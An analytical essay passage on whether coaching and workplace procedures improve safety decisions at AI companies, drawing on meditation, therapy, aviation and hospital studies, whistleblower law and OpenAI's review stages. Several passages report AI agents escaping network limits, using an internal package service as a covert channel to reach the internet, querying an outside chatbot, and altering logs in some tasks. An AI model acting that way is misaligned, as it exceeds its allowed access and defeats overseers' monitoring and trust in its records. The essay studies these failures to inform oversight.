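In *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Guilt and Prosocial Reparation* (2022), Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal reported eight experiments with more than 1,400 participants in total. In one, people recalled wronging somebody and divided an imaginary $100 among that person, a charity and themselves. Those who had done a breathing meditation gave about 17 per cent less to the person they had wronged. Across the experiments, meditation tended to reduce guilt and, with it, the wish to make amends.

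This partly supports the worry that coaching might relieve guilt a developer ought to act on, such as guilt about approving an unfinished safety test. But a developer who feels guilty about taking a weekend off because AI might end the world has nothing to repair, so losing that guilt would do little harm and might improve their work when they return.

A coach or meditation teacher therefore needs to find out what the guilt is about before trying to reduce it. The type of meditation may matter too. Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal found that participants were more willing to make amends after loving-kindness meditation, in which people direct good wishes towards others, than after breathing meditation. The exercises were short and the acts of repair mostly hypothetical, so the findings provide little evidence about somebody who has meditated for years or works with a coach every other week.

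### Rethink Wellbeing's extra hours

Rethink Wellbeing makes the boldest claim about performance among people close to AI safety, saying that its CBT Lab programme can add four to eight productive hours a week. Groups of about five or six meet online with a trained volunteer to practise cognitive behavioural therapy techniques for changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. Participants come from the effective altruism community, and only some work on AI.

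In its evaluation of the 2024 programme, Rethink Wellbeing combined two self-reported changes into a gain of eight hours a week. Participants said they were working 2.7 hours a week more than before. They also rated themselves about 19 per cent more productive while working, which Rethink Wellbeing converted into another 5.2 hours. About two-thirds of the gain therefore depends on participants' judgement of how well they were working. The rest is extra working time, which might be a bad sign in somebody who is already burning out.

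Of the 59 people who started, 48 answered the surveys at the beginning and after 12 weeks, and the calculation covers only them. Eight of the other 11 had dropped out, and Rethink Wellbeing acknowledged that leaving them out may have made the programme look more effective. If all 11 had gained nothing, the average gain would fall from about 8 hours to 6.4. Rethink Wellbeing valued the gain at $8,900 to $12,100 a year for an American graduate, which assumes that the improvement seen at 12 weeks would last all year.

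The comparison is between participants' later and earlier answers, so, as with Hudson's figures, it can't separate the programme's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway. Trimpop et al. (2026) showed why that matters in a randomised trial of online programmes for people waiting for psychotherapy. The programmes did not seem to work any better than waiting alone.

In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing reported a gain of five to nine hours among its first 42 participants and said it aimed to run a randomised trial the following year. The study it registered for 2024 was not randomised, according to the trial listing on Veeva. Participants chose between versions of the programme, all of which were treatments. In its call for applications for the winter of 2026–27, Rethink Wellbeing describes the study as a "controlled clinical trial", but says on the same page that the study had no untreated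 group and can't estimate cause and effect.

The fullest analysis is *Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026). It followed 218 participants over three years and found that productivity rose by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations. The researchers called the evidence preliminary. The team was not independent, since one member, Isik Akin, manages programmes at Rethink Wellbeing.

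The results were consistent across three years, so participants probably do feel more productive afterwards. It is unknown how much of that the programme caused. The figure may also not apply well to people at frontier AI companies. The 2023 participants worked an average of 23 hours a week before they started, and about a third of past participants were students. Someone who already works 70 hours a week probably can't gain eight more productive hours. None of these evaluations measured whether participants' decisions improved.

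### The missing study

A trial testing whether coaching improves safety would need to score participants' decisions. It could recruit evaluators, team leads and release managers from several frontier AI companies and randomly assign half of them to six months of coaching. The other half would get the same amount of time off work during the study, and coaching after it ended. If only the coached group got time off, any benefit might come from a few hours' rest rather than from the coaching.

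Before and after those six months, each participant would work through 12 realistic release files. Each file would contain test results, a summary of safeguards, a launch date and news of a rival. The participant would decide whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or order more tests, and would estimate the chance of serious harm. Six files would contain a serious hidden fault, such as a test that failed to measure the model's full ability. The other six would describe models that were safe to release, so nobody could score well by delaying everything.

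In one file, participants would learn that a model they had approved has a fault. Scorers would record whether they reopened the decision or defended it. This would show whether coaching makes people more willing to correct a mistake, or only more comfortable with having made it.

Three outside experts would score the answers without knowing who had received coaching or which answers came first. The researchers would publish the scoring rules in advance. Employers would never see individual scores, because participants might otherwise give the answers they thought their managers wanted. Participants would also fill in a burnout questionnaire, so the researchers could check whether those who felt better also made better decisions.

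The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the expected effect size. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80 per cent. For a moderate effect of 0.5, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or 62.7, so each group needs 63 people.

| Expected effect | Per group | Total | Recruits needed if 15% drop out |
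|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (moderate) | 63 | 126 | 149 |
| 0.32 (coaching trials after correction) | 154 | 308 | 363 |
| 0.29 (ratings by observers) | 187 | 374 | 440 |

The last row is the safest basis for planning, because outside experts would do the scoring and observers have usually reported smaller effects than participants have. Adjusting for each person's score on the first round of files would reduce the required sample. If scores before and after correlate at 0.6, it would fall by 36 per cent, from 374 to about 240.

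In a trial that randomises individuals, people who receive coaching might pass on what they learn to colleagues in the comparison group, which would complicate the results. Researchers could randomise whole teams instead, but members of a team tend to think alike, so each extra member adds less information. With teams of six and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' scores, the study would need 1.5 times as many people as one that randomised individuals.

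The coaching would be affordable. It cost $1,400 a person in the Mayo Clinic trial, so coaching half of 440 recruits would cost about $308,000, and coaching the other half afterwards would double that. It would be harder to persuade competing companies to let several hundred busy employees take part in a study that might embarrass the companies.

Very few of those people could be chief executives, since the industry has only a handful. Even a clear benefit among evaluators and team leads would not show whether coaching improves the judgement of the person who makes the final launch decision.

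## Changing working conditions and decision procedures

Coaching is meant to help people judge well under pressure. An employer can also reduce the pressure, for instance by giving evaluators three more weeks, or set up decisions so that one tired or frightened person can't make them alone. Airlines have done both for decades, and AI companies could copy some of their methods.

### Limits on pilots' hours

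In February 2009 a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Investigators thought fatigue had probably impaired the pilots but couldn't tell how much it had contributed. Congress still ordered stricter limits on pilots' hours, and these took effect in January 2014. A two-pilot crew may now fly passengers for at most eight or nine hours, within a working day limited to 9 to 14 hours depending on when they start and how many flights they make. Before that they must have ten hours off, including a chance to sleep for eight.

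A fixed limit applies whether or not pilots notice that they are tired. It also applies to every passenger airline, so none can gain an advantage by working its crews harder.

*Are Pilots at Risk of Accidents Due to Fatigue?* (Goode, 2003) compared 55 American airline accidents involving human error with pilots' normal schedules. Pilots spent 1 per cent of their working hours beyond the twelfth hour on duty, but 5 per cent of the accidents happened then. That was only three accidents, though, and crews may work such long days because of bad weather or faults, which are dangerous in themselves.

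Hospitals have run better experiments on working hours. Landrigan and colleagues found in 2004 that junior doctors in intensive care made 36 per cent more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on a shorter one. But in a larger trial at six children's intensive care units, published in 2020, doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter schedule and 79 on the longer one. Doctors on the shorter schedule looked after more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers allowed for this.

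An AI company that capped evaluators' hours but kept its launch date could leave them with the same amount of testing to do in less time. If GPT-4o's testers had worked half as many hours a day, the same tests would have required twice as many days or twice as many people.

### Training juniors to challenge captains

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. Investigators concluded that the other two crew members either hadn't grasped how little fuel was left or hadn't made the captain understand it. Airlines and NASA then developed crew resource management, which teaches captains to ask for correction and juniors to give it. In simulators, first officers practise naming a concern, proposing an action and, if the captain still doesn't respond, taking control. This training makes speaking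 up part of the job, so it is less of a personal accusation.

American investigators reviewed 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew had made mistakes. The captain had been flying in more than 80 per cent of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. This suggests that first officers found it harder to correct captains than captains did to correct first officers, but captains may also have taken the more difficult landings.

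*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of the training. Crews generally liked it, and their attitudes and behaviour tended to improve. The evaluations could not establish that the training prevented accidents, which are rare and have many causes.

Surgery offers more evidence, because deaths are common enough to count. Neily and colleagues (2010) compared 74 American veterans' hospitals that had adopted similar training with 34 that had not yet adopted it. The surgical death rate fell by 18 per cent in the trained hospitals and 7 per cent in the others. However, the trained hospitals started with a higher rate, 17 deaths per 1,000 operations against 15, and both groups ended at 14, so some of the improvement may have been a return towards the average.

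At an AI company, this training could help in a launch meeting where five of eight people have doubts but each waits for somebody else to object. The chair could ask everybody to write down their views beforehand, and evaluators could rehearse telling a hurried manager that a test was inadequate. Managers have different incentives from captains, though, because a captain who ignores a first officer's warning may die in the same crash, while a manager may get a bonus after ignoring an evaluator.

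### Confidential incident reports

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach, but only their own company had heard about it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects reports of such near misses from the whole industry.

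NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. Analysts remove names from each report and warn airlines and officials about hazards. The FAA won't usually fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

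People have sent in more than two million reports, so they evidently trust the system, but nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more danger or more willingness to report.

A similar system might have helped AI companies before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had used an internal service for storing software packages as a message board and then as a route to the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If an engineer elsewhere had seen a model try this, a confidential report could have warned OpenAI. But perhaps 20 people have worked on a particular model, whereas thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so removing the writer's name might not hide who wrote the report. Removing the technical details as well would make it less useful.

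### Matching measures to pressures

No single measure deals with every pressure on AI staff. The table pairs each pressure with a measure that could reduce it or limit its effect.

| Pressure | Measure | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Haste and fatigue | A minimum testing period, with capped hours, that restarts if the model changes much | Managers may add tests without adding days |
| Motivated reasoning | Release criteria that the team writes before seeing the results | The criteria may leave out a new danger |
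| Money at stake | Reviewers who own no shares and don't rely on the company for work | They know the model less well than its makers |
| Fear of a rival | Written evidence about the rival, checked by someone outside the launch team | Good evidence may not exist |
| Silence | Anonymous reports that reach the board | In a small team, managers may guess the author |

Protected testing time means that if a model reaches testers late, the developer delays the launch by the same number of days. If testers are due to have ten days and the model arrives four days late, they would normally lose 40 per cent of their time. With protected time, they keep all ten days and the launch moves back four days.

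Criteria fixed in advance make it harder to explain away a bad result. The model that altered logs in 3 of 200 tasks could plausibly have had a true rate as high as 4.3 per cent. If the team had agreed beforehand to release it only if the top of the plausible range was below 3 per cent, the model would fail. If the team then ran 2,000 tasks and found altered logs in 30, the top of the range would fall to about 2.1 per cent and the model would pass. The agreed threshold prevents a frightened researcher from demanding endless tests, or an eager one from deciding after the event that 4.3 per cent is fine.

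Medical trials give some evidence that such commitments matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed too, such as the standard of ordinary care, but the drop is large.

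The best evidence for independent reviewers comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

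In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on-site reviews by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI arranged these reviews itself, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that who selects and pays a reviewer matters a great deal. A California bill, SB 813, would have the state designate qualified assessors. Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for the bill in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, after it had passed the legislature.

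### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Both reviews cover the model and its safeguards (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). The earlier review matters because a model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A company that checked models only before release could miss harm that happens months earlier, such as the Hugging Face attack.

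OpenAI already uses these reviews and also wants teams to write full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

OpenAI applied its release standards in September when it withheld the unreliable GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Customers would probably have disliked that model anyway, so withholding it was an easier test of those standards than withholding a model that customers love and reviewers think is dangerous.

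### Legal protection for people who report risks

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) noted. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains who can report problems without losing legal protection:

- Any employee may report a breach of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own framework or a false statement about catastrophic risk.
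- Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The danger must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell the board about reports every quarter. This could help an engineer who finds, a week before launch, that the monitoring software misses one action in fifty. The engineer can report a possible false statement if the company has publicly claimed to monitor everything, but may have to show a danger to more than 50 people if it has promised only "appropriate monitoring". Precise public promises therefore protect staff better, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

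The law also leaves out contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing, and doesn't explicitly protect people who go to the press. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in in under 11 minutes. But an employee can also sue for damages, and much of the burden of proof then falls on the company.

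There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used these protections. California's first anonymised summaries of safety incidents are due in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken another part of the law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). When California sued OpenAI in November over its escaped agents, the cover page of the complaint cited unfair-competition and nuisance law instead.

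From 2 August 2026, the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and relatives as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go public. But it protects people who report broken rules, so it may not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks none. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reports about AI, but there seem to be no public figures on its use.

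The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect private-sector staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no law has been broken. The bill was still pending in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called for a stronger version.

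An employee who can't tell whether any of these laws applies needs advice before saying anything. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, Stein-Perlman offered staff at five AI companies confidential calls and introductions to employment lawyers, former insiders and media advisers. The offer was an experiment promised to last at least a month, so it may no longer be available. A permanent service with its own funding would be more useful, since employees may discover a problem at any time.

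### Paperwork and rewritten rules

A safety case can become an exercise in filling in forms. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. An AI team that already believes its model is safe could produce a long safety case that is just as useless. The dissenting report that OpenAI's guidelines call for is a sensible precaution, provided that its author has time to write it and would not suffer for being right.

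The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the right remedy depends on whether staff missed the warnings or managers ignored them.

Leaders can also rewrite the criteria. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could "adjust" its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar ones, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). The framework requires the company to announce any such change and to confirm first that the danger has actually changed. Even so, it again lets competition with rivals influence a decision that fixed criteria should protect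 from it. The same revision dropped persuasion as a tracked category, less than a year after the reports about GPT-4o's persuasion tests. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the changes improved the rules or just made them more convenient for the company.

A ban on changing criteria would cause other problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited access. A team that followed only its original criteria would have kept the model in use. One compromise would let staff tighten criteria at any time but apply looser ones only to the next model, after people with no stake in the current launch have approved them.

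Rules also depend on people applying them when it is inconvenient. In the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, an agent in training found a gap in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI's newer monitoring rules allow roughly an hour, though they may not have covered that run. The staff may have had good technical reasons for taking longer. OpenAI's system now pauses work automatically when a model reaches the internet, so stopping no longer depends on someone being willing to do it, though people still decide when to restart.

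### Combining coaching with procedures

Crew resource management already combines formal procedures with individual learning. Airlines require the training and make challenging the captain part of cockpit routines, but captains also have to learn to hear "you're wrong" without taking it as an insult. A coach could help a manager at an AI company learn the same skill.

If the team whose model leaked secrets in 6 of 120 attempts had set a limit of 1 per cent in advance, the model would fail, and the team lead might ask for an exception. A coach could help the lead notice how much of the argument for an exception comes from pride in the feature. If the coaching fails, a reviewer who owns no shares in the company can still refuse the request. If the lead is right that nobody could use the attack in practice, the same reviewer can approve it, and users won't have to rely on the lead's own judgement.

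A coach could also help a junior evaluator rehearse a difficult conversation with a manager, but can't promise that the law will protect the evaluator afterwards. Evaluators need a reporting channel as well, because confidentiality may prevent a coach from telling anyone even if five clients separately mention the same neglected test.

Some procedures create new strain. An evaluator with the power to stop a launch may have to disappoint hundreds of colleagues, some of whom will lose money. A coach could help, and the evaluator would also need a manager who doesn't hold the delay against them at the next performance review.
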